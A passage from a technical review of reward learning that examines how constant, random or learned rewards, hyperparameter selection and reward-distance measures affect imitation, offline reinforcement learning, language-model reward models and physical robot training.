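Suppose the expert never falls but the learner often does. The absorbing state then appears only in the learner's recordings, and the reward log D − log(1 − D) is negative there. If it is −0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, a fall lowers the return by 9.9. If instead the expert finishes a task early and the learner takes longer, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's recordings, so its reward is positive. At 0.1 per step, finishing adds 9.9 to the return. The demonstrations now determine whether ending the episode is good or bad. Kostrikov and colleagues let the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate the discounted sum of these rewards from the added steps, because calculating it directly made training much less stable.

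Orsini and colleagues tested the remedy in their large comparison of adversarial methods. In five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones usually mean better behaviour. Four of these tasks use robots that can fall, and the fifth uses a simulated hand that can drop its pen. Before they added absorbing states, the always-positive reward −log(1 − D) often did best on these tasks and the always-negative log D did worse, as their signs would predict. The researchers concluded that much of the learning had come from this bias more than from imitating the expert.

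The correction also changed which formula looked best. With absorbing states, log D − log(1 − D) did best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, log D was close behind, and −log(1 − D) fell short on the humanoid and the pen. A comparison of reward formulas that ignores how episodes end therefore partly reflects the constants built into the formulas.

Absorbing states work less well when an episode can end in both success and failure. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compared reward formulas on five small grid tasks. Two tasks end early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order, or touching lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs. The constant reward of −0.69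 is log D with D fixed at 0.5, so the agent in that column had no demonstrations.

| What ends the episode early | Constant −0.69 | log D | Absorbing states | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 25% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Opening any of four doors (only red counts) | 38% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Opening the blue door (red must come first) | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
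| Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With a constant reward, the agent solved the first task perfectly, so success on that task is not evidence of imitation. With four doors, the agent went to the nearest one, which is red a quarter of the time. The paper's text gives its success rate as 25%, but the table gives 38%. The task with two doors in a fixed order is a much better test, because the agent never solved it with the constant reward.

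The absorbing state is the same whether the agent reached the goal or the lava. If most of the learned reward comes from that state, the agent may not learn to prefer the goal. Jena and colleagues also point out that users may be unable to add an absorbing state to an environment they don't control. However, they reimplemented Kostrikov and colleagues' method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which may explain some of the method's shortfall.

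An always-positive reward failed almost completely on these tasks, with success rates of 3% or less, because an agent can collect more reward by delaying than by finishing, as in Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state example. For an idealised discriminator that gives R for each expert action and zero for any other, Jena and colleagues calculate that delaying yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.62. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, an agent one step from the goal gets a return of about 50R if it keeps delaying, but only R if it finishes.

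Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Their argument assumes that the discriminator already rewards expert actions and penalises all others. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that early in training, nearly everything the agent does looks unlike the expert and earns a penalty. The demonstrations on the grid tasks lasted only about ten steps, so the good results there do not show that the formula is safe to use for a robot that must stay upright for 1,000 steps.

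### Constant rewards on fixed datasets

An offline reinforcement learning agent learns only from recordings and the rewards attached to them, so it cannot discover for itself that staying upright prolongs the episode. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested how much those rewards matter by replacing every reward in datasets from D4RL, a public collection of such recordings, with either zero or the dataset's average reward.

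The table gives average returns over three runs with one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression. "Random" recordings come from an untrained policy, "medium" ones from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data from every stage of training up to the medium level.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
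| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

On the medium datasets for both robots, a constant reward did nearly as well as the true one, or better. This is partly because advantage-weighted regression trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on actions that led to higher returns than expected. When every reward is zero, no action does better than expected, so all the weights are equal and the method becomes behavioural cloning. The agent still learns from the recordings of a partly trained policy, which contain substantial information about the task.

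The average reward worked better than zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, but neither was consistently better on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. The survival bonus may again explain the difference, since a positive constant gives longer recordings a higher total reward. Shin and colleagues do not test this explanation, and three runs is a small sample.

They conclude that a learned reward is unnecessary when the data come only from experts, because a trivial reward often gives expert performance. The HalfCheetah row is weak support for this. The policy trained on expert data earned only 468 even with the true reward, compared with 4,096 for a policy trained on mediocre data, so the algorithm failed to use the expert recordings at all. Similar scores across rewards do not show that the reward is unnecessary if the agent fails under all of them.

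### Random and negated rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) used more extreme controls. It trained agents on zero rewards, on random numbers between 0 and 1, and on the true reward multiplied by −1, which penalises whatever the task rewards. In total, it trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. The table gives results for ATAC, one of the most robust algorithms, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

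| Dataset | Recordings | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
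| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Imitation explains the results in the last row, where the recordings are already near-optimal, but not the results on Hopper's medium data. There, all three wrong rewards produced policies far better than the recordings and the cloned policy, and slightly better than the policy trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues begin their explanation with pessimism. An offline learner can't try an action to see what happens, so many algorithms assume that actions missing from the data turn out badly. This gives the agent a reason to stay in situations that the recordings cover, whatever the reward. The agent also has to look ahead, because a familiar action may lead to a state from which no recording continues.

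A calculation shows why even a negated reward can work. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99, and suppose the learner assigns a value of −200 to anything outside the data, the lowest value that Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC allow when no reward is below −1. With zero rewards, a policy that stays inside the data forever is worth 0, and one that leaves after 50 steps is worth −200 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −121. If every recorded step has the worst reward, −1, staying is worth −100 and leaving after 50 steps is worth about −160. The agent prefers to stay in both cases.

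Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the dataset's reward, whether or not that reward is correct, with a policy that never leaves the data. The proof assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do. When only one way of behaving stays within the data, and it is a good one, the reward hardly matters.

The data also have to favour good behaviour, and Hopper's do because recordings stop when the robot falls. In its medium dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that stays within the data for longer also tends to hop well. The recorded robots stayed up for 457 steps on average. Policies trained with ATAC stayed up for 808 steps with the true reward and for nearly all 1,000 with any of the wrong ones. HalfCheetah has no such bias because all its recordings last 1,000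 steps. Policies trained there with wrong rewards performed at best about as well as imitation, and on the mixture of medium and expert data they did considerably worse than cloning.

The researchers strengthened the effect by deleting the final steps of falls from Hopper's data before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise, falling would have counted as familiar behaviour. To separate the effect of this edit from that of the wrong rewards, they also trained on the true reward with the same steps deleted. ATAC's score then rose only slightly on the medium data, to 88.1, but it rose from 5.6 to 18.8 on the random data, so most of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there came from deleting the falls. The edit requires knowing which steps are falls, and that information came from the benchmark's own rule for ending episodes.

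Li and colleagues also used the true reward to tune ATAC's degree of pessimism. For each dataset and training reward, they tried up to four settings and reran the best one with ten new random seeds. Even the agents trained on zero rewards therefore used settings chosen with the true reward. The experiments still show that the reward labels in the data can matter very little, but they do not show that someone without the true reward could have obtained the same policies.

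The effect also depends on the algorithm. On medium data for Walker, a two-legged robot, ATAC scored 87 with the true reward and between 73 and 77 with wrong ones. CQL scored 81 with the true reward but only 2 when the rewards were all zero and 1 when they were random.

Robot-arm tasks showed a similar pattern for a different reason. Li and colleagues used scripted policies, most of them with added noise, to generate recordings for 15 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and tested the trained agents on new goals. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with its negation, compared with 58% for cloning. But the researchers had changed the environment to end an episode and mark its last state whenever the arm reached the goal. Failed attempts ran until the time limit and received no mark, so the marker was effectively a success label. Li and colleagues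 acknowledge that data from the unmodified benchmark would generally lack this helpful bias.

They suggest that researchers run wrong rewards alongside the true one and report how far a dataset helps on its own. Their measure is

J* / (J* − J_worst)

where J* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest true return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If 100 is the best achievable score, Hopper's medium data get 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12, and HalfCheetah's mixture of medium and expert data gets about 1.7. A high value means that a good score on the dataset is weak evidence for any learned reward.

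The same control helps interpret Yuan and colleagues' experiment with a hundred crowd workers. On the walking robots, the offline algorithm IQL scored about 82 with the manual reward and 73 with crowd labels, but Yuan and colleagues did not report a run with constant rewards. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL averaged 49 with zero rewards and 74 with the true reward over nine datasets for the same three robots. The crowd labels therefore probably contributed something, though much less than comparing 73 with a score of zero would suggest. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams' versions of IQL performed differently, and deleting the falls hurt IQL even when it had the true reward.

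Selecting the data can specify a task. On a benchmark for safe behaviour, Li and colleagues deleted every step marked as unsafe and trained agents on the rest with ordinary offline algorithms. The agents did about as well as specialised safety methods on many tasks, but far exceeded the safety limit on tasks that require circling an area. Someone still had to mark the unsafe steps, so the supervision came from the choice of data instead of the reward.

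### Data that need an informative reward

A constant reward works poorly when the recordings show many different behaviors. In the maze data that Shin and colleagues used, the agent travels between randomly chosen points. Every route is equally familiar, so an agent can't learn which destination matters by staying within the data. In the medium maze, the agent scored about a quarter as much with a constant reward as with the true reward.

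Hopper's replay data, a milder case, come from many versions of the policy, so an agent can stay upright in several ways, some much slower than others. ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward but 48 to 77 with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data can make the policy worse when no good reward is available, although researchers usually want their data to be as varied as possible.

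Datasets like the mazes can show whether a learned reward helps. Shin and colleagues fitted rewards to a handful of comparisons, chosen because several copies of the reward network gave conflicting predictions for them, and then trained policies offline. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the policy trained on the true reward. In the small maze, the learned reward scored 93.5, while a constant reward would score about 13. On Hopper's medium data, the learned reward scored 93.6, but a constant reward would score about 104. Only the maze result therefore shows that the agent learned anything from the comparisons.

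The labels in those runs came from the true reward, but in a pilot study, six people compared clips from the medium maze to teach the agent where the goal was. The best version of the method scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 from the true reward and far above the 31 to 35 from constant rewards. The study is small, but it combines human labels with a task on which uninformative rewards fail, which few of the benchmark results above do.

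Training opposite behaviours from one dataset is an even clearer control. Shin and colleagues made 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached and trained three policies on them, each with a reward learned from different preferences. One policy kept the pole balanced for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another spun it clockwise for 128 steps, and the third spun it anticlockwise for 190, compared with about 72 in each direction in the recordings. Since all three used the same data, their differences must have come from the learned rewards. In another experiment, all six participants taught an agent to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit.

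Freire and colleagues designed a task in which demonstrations lack the information the learner needs. An expert starts at the root of a small decision tree and always takes the right-hand branch, which leads to the best outcome. The learner starts on the left-hand branch, which the expert never visits, and the better choice there is to go left again. All methods that learned from demonstrations failed. Those that rewarded particular actions did worse than chance because they had learned to reward going right. The comparison method succeeded easily because it could obtain comparisons of the learner's own attempts. But those comparisons came from the true reward, so the task shows only that comparisons can provide the needed information, not that people would provide it correctly.

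### Random rewards for language models

Language models can also improve when trained with rewards that contain no information. Researchers often train them on mathematics with a verifiable reward, given when the final answer matches the known one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave rewards at random instead. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model built for mathematics, by about 21 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding incorrect answers raised accuracy by about 24 points, and rewarding correct ones by about 29. Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, often gained nothing when rewarded at random or for incorrect answers.

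Like the explanation for offline learning, theirs combines a bias in the algorithm with behaviour that was already good. Before training, the Qwen model reasoned partly in computer code in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. This limit, called clipping, tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often, even though the effects of random rewards should otherwise cancel out on average. After training, more than 90% of answers contained code. When the researchers disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

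Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly about 55% of the time, compared with about 4% for a Llama model of similar size. Spurious rewards may therefore have helped the model recall memorised answers. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can have both useful habits and memorised problems.

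To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

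## Choosing settings, checkpoints and rewards without the true reward

Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose settings even for agents trained with every reward set to zero. Imitation researchers also commonly train many agents, score each one on the environment's reward, and keep the settings that scored best. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this is contradictory, because anyone who has that reward can train an agent on it directly instead of imitating. Someone who has only demonstrations must choose settings another way, and the scores of agents tuned with the true reward do not show how well that would work.

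### Tuning by substitute measures

Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents. They used five Gym robots and four tasks for the simulated Adroit hand: the three from Orsini and colleagues' study and one in which the hand moves an object to a target. They tested behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, which rewards the agent for keeping its distribution of states and actions close to the demonstrator's. For each algorithm and task, they drew 100 random configurations and trained each with five random seeds.

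They then simulated a practitioner who can try only 25 configurations. They drew 25 of the 100, picked the agent that ranked best on a substitute measure, and only then looked up its true return. They repeated this 100 times for each measure.

The simplest measure was action error, the squared difference between the agent's action and the demonstrator's in the recorded states. It requires no simulation, but it doesn't measure what happens after the agent makes a mistake.

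State divergence compares the states that the agent and the demonstrator visit, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of states would have to move to match the other. In the five-cell corridor, the demonstrator's four steps end in cells 4, 5, 5 and 5. A learner whose steps end in cells 4, 5, 4 and 5 is one cell off in one state out of four, so the distance is 0.25. A learner that always goes left ends in cells 2, 1, 1 and 1, at a distance of 3.5.

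A third measure, random network distillation, starts from two networks with random weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the demonstrator's states, so the prediction error is small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. The last substitute was the imitation return, which is the total learned reward.

State divergence did best for all three algorithms. Using it to choose both the algorithm and the settings produced agents that performed about as well as the demonstrator on the Gym robots and the hand. Random network distillation worked well on the robots but not on the hand. Action error was worse than state divergence, though in some cases using it produced agents with at least 75% of the demonstrator's score.

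The imitation return was usually the worst guide, except for PWIL on the Gym robots, where it roughly tied with action error. Hussenot and colleagues explain that the reward keeps changing in adversarial imitation, so totals from different runs are not comparable. With the reward −log(1 − D), for example, an untrained discriminator gives even a bad policy 0.69 per step. A sharp discriminator that assigns the same policy D = 0.1 gives it a reward of only 0.11. A learned reward can therefore be good enough to train a policy but useless for deciding which of two policies is better, because choosing the highest total could favour the run with the weakest discriminator.

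When selection used the true return, all three algorithms, including cloning, matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. Some cloned policies did much better than the policy they copied. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the selection, since picking the highest of many varying scores favours lucky agents. On the hand tasks, each algorithm did far worse when selection used a substitute measure. Published results tuned on the true return can therefore greatly overstate how well an algorithm would perform for someone without access to that return.

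Another option is to tune on a similar task that has a reward and reuse the settings. This is legitimate for a new task, but the results were uneven. On a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the demonstrator, adversarial imitation scored 1.10 on Humanoid with settings chosen on Humanoid, but 0.06 with settings chosen on Hopper. Cloning, which has fewer settings that can go wrong, fell only from 0.65 to 0.45. Tuning on several tasks helped, but choosing settings by state divergence on the task itself still did better on average.

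These demonstrators were synthetic too. Hussenot and colleagues trained the Gym demonstrators on the environment's reward and took the hand recordings from D4RL's "expert" data, which trained agents had generated. State divergence assumes that a good learner can visit the same states as the demonstrator equally often. Orsini and colleagues' human recordings broke this assumption because people stopped when they considered the task done. State divergence might therefore be less reliable for choosing among imitators of a person than among imitators of a trained agent. It also requires a meaningful distance between states, which is hard to define for camera images. Hussenot and colleagues leave images and imperfect demonstrations to later work.

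### Ranking robot checkpoints without trials

State divergence also requires running every candidate policy. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) would need dozens of supervised trials. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks checkpoints using only their predictions on recordings of successful attempts.

The usual way to choose between policies without the true reward is to compare their average prediction error on held-out demonstrations. But a policy that copies almost every action perfectly and drops the cup once can have a lower average error than one that wobbles throughout and completes the task. RACE corrects for this in two steps.

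First, it sets a tolerance for each moment of a recording. The program finds similar moments in the recordings and measures how much the recorded actions differ from one another. The tolerance η comes out tight where successful attempts agree, such as when placing an object precisely, and loose where they vary. If the policy's prediction deviates from the recorded action by δ, the score for that moment is

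w = exp(−(δ/η − 1)) if δ > η, and 1 otherwise

A deviation of twice the tolerance scores e⁻¹, or 0.37. (The program calculates this separately for movement and rotation, or for each joint, and then combines the scores.)

Second, the program multiplies the scores together step by step and averages the running product. If a ten-step recording contains one error that scores 0.37 and every other step scores 1, the average is 0.49 when the error comes at step 3 and 0.87 when it comes at step 9. An ordinary average would be 0.94 in both cases, although a policy that goes wrong at step 3 may never reach the later states on which it scored well.

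Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and twelve checkpoints per run. With ten held-out demonstrations, the rank correlation with true success rates was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for the training loss on the same demonstrations, and −0.22 for squared action error. RACE's first choice was the best checkpoint in 44% of runs, and its top three included the best in 75%. On one task, clearing objects into a drawer, the loss picked better checkpoints than RACE. They also ran 1,800 trials on a physical robot arm to check the rankings for six tasks, and RACE again followed success more closely than the other measures.

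RACE doesn't need a reward at each step or examples of failure, but someone has to supply recordings of attempts known to have succeeded. On the physical robot, the researchers used 30 human demonstrations per task to rank checkpoints and only 20 to train on the task.

The main results also depend on scoring settings adjusted to each task. With the same settings for every task, the correlation in simulation, averaged over three sources of recordings, fell from 0.80 to 0.69. That is still well above the 0.48 of the best competing method. It is also the fairer estimate for a new task, because adjusting the settings well would presumably require some trial results. Kim and colleagues also note that RACE gives only a ranking. A user still has to run the best checkpoint to learn whether it succeeds 90% of the time or 30%.

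Prediction error can be more useful for other choices. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, used it to choose training recordings from a large mixed collection. On a simulated task of moving an object past a wall, they compared choosing recordings by true success rate with choosing them by the loss on a few held-out demonstrations. The policy trained on recordings chosen by loss succeeded only slightly less often than the one using true success rate, and about seven times as often as one trained on the whole collection. They call the loss a noisy predictor of performance that still provides a useful signal. The noise may matter less here because the choice is between good and bad recordings, whereas checkpoints from one run can be nearly equal in quality.

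### Measuring the distance between rewards

A designer could check the learned reward before training on it, instead of judging the finished policy. If a policy fails, its score doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the reinforcement learning went badly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that compares two rewards without training any policy.

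Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because potential-based shaping can change every number and leave the best policy the same. EPIC therefore first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + average of [γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The added terms estimate the potentials of s and s' from the reward and subtract them. If the corridor has a potential of 10 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, γ = 0.9 and no other reward, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 has a reward of 9. If all five cells are equally likely to be drawn, the three added terms are −7.38, −1.8 and 0.18. The standard form is therefore 0, as it should be for a reward that consists only of shaping.

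EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the distance also ignores scale and any added constant, so two rewards with different values can be at distance zero. Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward's distance from the ground-truth reward predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in environments not used to learn that reward.

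The random draws cause trouble for learned rewards. Because EPIC draws S and S' independently, it evaluates the reward on impossible steps, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 5. A network fitted to real behaviour has never seen such a step and may output anything. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a variant called DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment, so that nearly all the steps it evaluates are possible. They compared both distances on a simulated arm that reaches for a target:

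| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | DARD distance | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Network fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Network fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

By EPIC distance, the network fitted to comparisons is closer to the true reward than the network fitted to reward values, although the comparison network trained a much worse policy. DARD distance orders the two correctly, but the gap between them is small given the large difference in return. In a second environment, where the agent dodges bouncing balls, a reward at a DARD distance of 0.110 trained a policy that did slightly better than one trained on the true reward (10.8 against 9.6). DARD can rank rewards for one task, but no fixed distance separates good rewards from bad ones.

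DARD also needs an accurate model of how the environment responds. Wulfe and colleagues found it poorly suited to tasks where all nearby steps earn almost the same reward, such as when a robot moves in tiny steps and the reward is its distance from a goal. Small errors in the learned reward then outweigh the real differences.

Both methods need the true reward as the reference. Researchers can use them to compare ways of learning rewards on benchmarks, but the designer of a new task can't use them to check whether a learned reward is right. The designer could measure the distance between two learned rewards. A large distance would suggest that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one, and a small distance could mean that both share the same error.

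### Benchmarks for language reward models

For a chatbot, no formula defines a good answer, so benchmarks use labelled answers in place of a true reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them with one acceptable answer and three bad ones. A reward model passes an item if it scores the acceptable answer highest, and random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

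A reward model's score measures its agreement with labels that come from a mixture of programs, other models and the researchers' own judgement. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. A program checked whether answers followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote over generated answers and then verified every item by hand. For some prompts, they produced the bad answers by having a model answer a slightly altered question.

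Malik and colleagues tested in two settings whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness. In the first, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the picked answers was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

In the second, they used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. The origin of the reward model mattered more. The language model was a version of Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. Reward models built from a different descendant of Llama often failed to improve it, even when they were among the top scorers. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks.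 They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The difference may arise partly because picking among 16 answers leaves the language model unchanged, whereas training pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues also used downstream scores to select their PPO results. They tried a range of settings and reported the intermediate checkpoint with the highest average on nine tests of ability. Someone without such tests would not know when to stop training.

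Papers from 2026 confirm that a reward model's accuracy on labelled answers only weakly predicts training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation with PPO results of 0.37 for its own benchmark, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier ones. The new benchmark's correlation with the results of picking the best of several answers was only 0.26, so the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found does not hold for every kind of task.

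*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts predicted training results poorly, apparently because a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as a preference for longer answers. On one set of labelled comparisons, a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with training results. If this holds up, developers could choose reward models more reliably, but they would need a trustworthy way to judge the reasons as well as a label for each answer.

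### What picks the winning reward code

Language models that write reward functions as code seem to avoid most of these problems, since people can read the code and run it with little compute. But these systems write many candidate reward functions and need a way to choose the best one.

Ma, Liang and colleagues' *Eureka* (2023) uses the ground-truth reward to choose among candidate reward functions. The algorithm requires it as an input, in the form of a fitness function F that scores any trained policy. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per round for five rounds, and the researchers ran the whole search five times, producing 400 candidates. Whenever GPT-4 revised the best candidate, it also received the values of F recorded during training. The final comparison also used F to choose the best of ten checkpoints from each training run, though it did so for every method.

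Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A baseline in the same experiments, called "Sparse", trained directly on F. Eureka therefore turned a score that is hard to learn from into one that is easy to learn from. This is valuable when success is easy to check but hard to reach by chance, as in passing an object from one robot hand to the other, where F is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

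Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may be unavailable or may not capture what people want. In a smaller experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, but a large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it. *REvolve* (2024) applies a similar evolutionary search to driving, among other tasks, and keeps the reward functions whose policies human judges score highest. Human judgement then replaces the task score, but people must watch new policies in every round.

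Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these people with a vision-language model. In their system, RDA, GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it with both hands. GPT-5 then writes four or eight reward functions, and RDA trains a policy on each. GPT-5 scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 from images of the resulting behaviour. RDA selects the reward function with the highest average score, without using the benchmark's success rate.

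RDA builds the ground-truth reward into the reward itself instead of using it in the selection step. The prompts include the environment's code with its success condition, and they ask for a large bonus when the success check passes. In the published example, a robot plugs a charger into a socket, and the check requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians of its final position. Passing earns a bonus of 8 points, out of a maximum of 14.8 per step. The reward code also takes the distance and angle to the goal from the same benchmark function.

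Visual judgements can still catch faults that the success check misses. Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks, where it did slightly better than Eureka, and on four humanoid tasks. On the humanoid tasks, it succeeded slightly less often than Eureka but followed the instructions better, with an alignment score of 0.70 against 0.47. In the package task, an early policy always delivered the box, but by leaning on it with its torso. A search guided only by success would have had no basis for changing this. RDA revised the reward to require contact with both hands, and the alignment score rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

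Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, assigned those alignment scores. It may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5, which would bias the scores toward the system that GPT-5 guided. Ratings from people, like those Ma and colleagues collected for the running humanoid, would be stronger evidence. All 16 tasks also already had a success check, so the experiments do not test whether RDA could design a reward for a task without one.

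## Physical robots, where no ready-made reward exists

A simulator records the position of every object, so it can check whether a charger is in its socket. A physical robot has only cameras and joint sensors, which leaves researchers without a benchmark reward for training an expert, answering comparison queries or tuning settings. Physical robots are therefore the strongest test of whether learned rewards can work without a ground-truth reward.

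One way to provide a reward is to install sensors that measure the outcome, but each new task needs new equipment. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier projects that used thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open.

Engineers can also write a reward formula using what the robot already measures, but the formula may leave out what matters. Singh and colleagues tried this on a task where an arm drapes a cloth over a box, rewarding the arm for moving its gripper close to a target position. The gripper moved there in a straight line, and the cloth did not cover the box. Reward code like Eureka's has a similar limitation, because it usually needs object positions, which a physical robot must estimate from images. The remaining options are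 to learn a reward from images or to have a person give it.

Most of the studies below report only 10 or 20 trials per condition because someone has to supervise every trial. With 20 trials, the standard error for a policy that succeeds half the time is 11 percentage points, so small differences in success rate could easily be due to chance.

### Success classifiers

Singh and colleagues used a success classifier trained on images of the finished task. The reward is log p, where p is the classifier's estimated probability that an image shows success. This reward is −4.6 at p = 0.01, −0.69 at p = 0.5, and −0.01 at p = 0.99. The robot therefore receives a higher reward as it approaches the goal, provided that p rises gradually.

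The estimate is reliable only for images similar to the training set. For example, an arm might have to push a mug onto a coaster, with every failure image showing the mug somewhere else on the table. No training image shows the gripper covering the coaster, and the classifier may give that view p = 0.9. The policy eventually reaches this position by chance and receives −0.1 per step there, while a mug halfway to the coaster, with p = 0.05, receives −3.0. The policy therefore learns to cover the coaster. More training makes this worse, because the policy gets better at reaching the position and the classifier never changes.

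An earlier method called VICE applies the standard remedy of adding the policy's own images to the failure set. Once images of the covered coaster are in it, their p falls and the policy has to try something else. The policy's real successes also enter the failure set, but this does limited damage. In a simplified version with equal numbers of images from each set, an ideal classifier gives an image the probability

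p = f_E / (f_E + f_P)

where f_E is how often the image occurs among the person's examples and f_P how often it occurs among the policy's images. The covered coaster never occurs among the examples, so its p is 0. A mug on the coaster has p = 0.5 if it is equally common in both sets, and more if the policy rarely gets there.

VICE can need thousands of success images. Singh and colleagues needed only 80 per task because they also had a person label an occasional image. At fixed intervals, the person checks the image that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last check. If it is a success, it is added to the examples. The researchers found this more effective than checking the images the classifier was least sure of, since a policy can exploit only images that the classifier rates as likely successes.

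They tested four versions on a physical arm that learned from camera images, with ten trials each.

| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Policy's images as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

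The fixed classifier failed on every task, so the remedies were necessary. The arm usually chose the nearest of several free slots on the shelf, which a reward based on a single goal picture would not have allowed.

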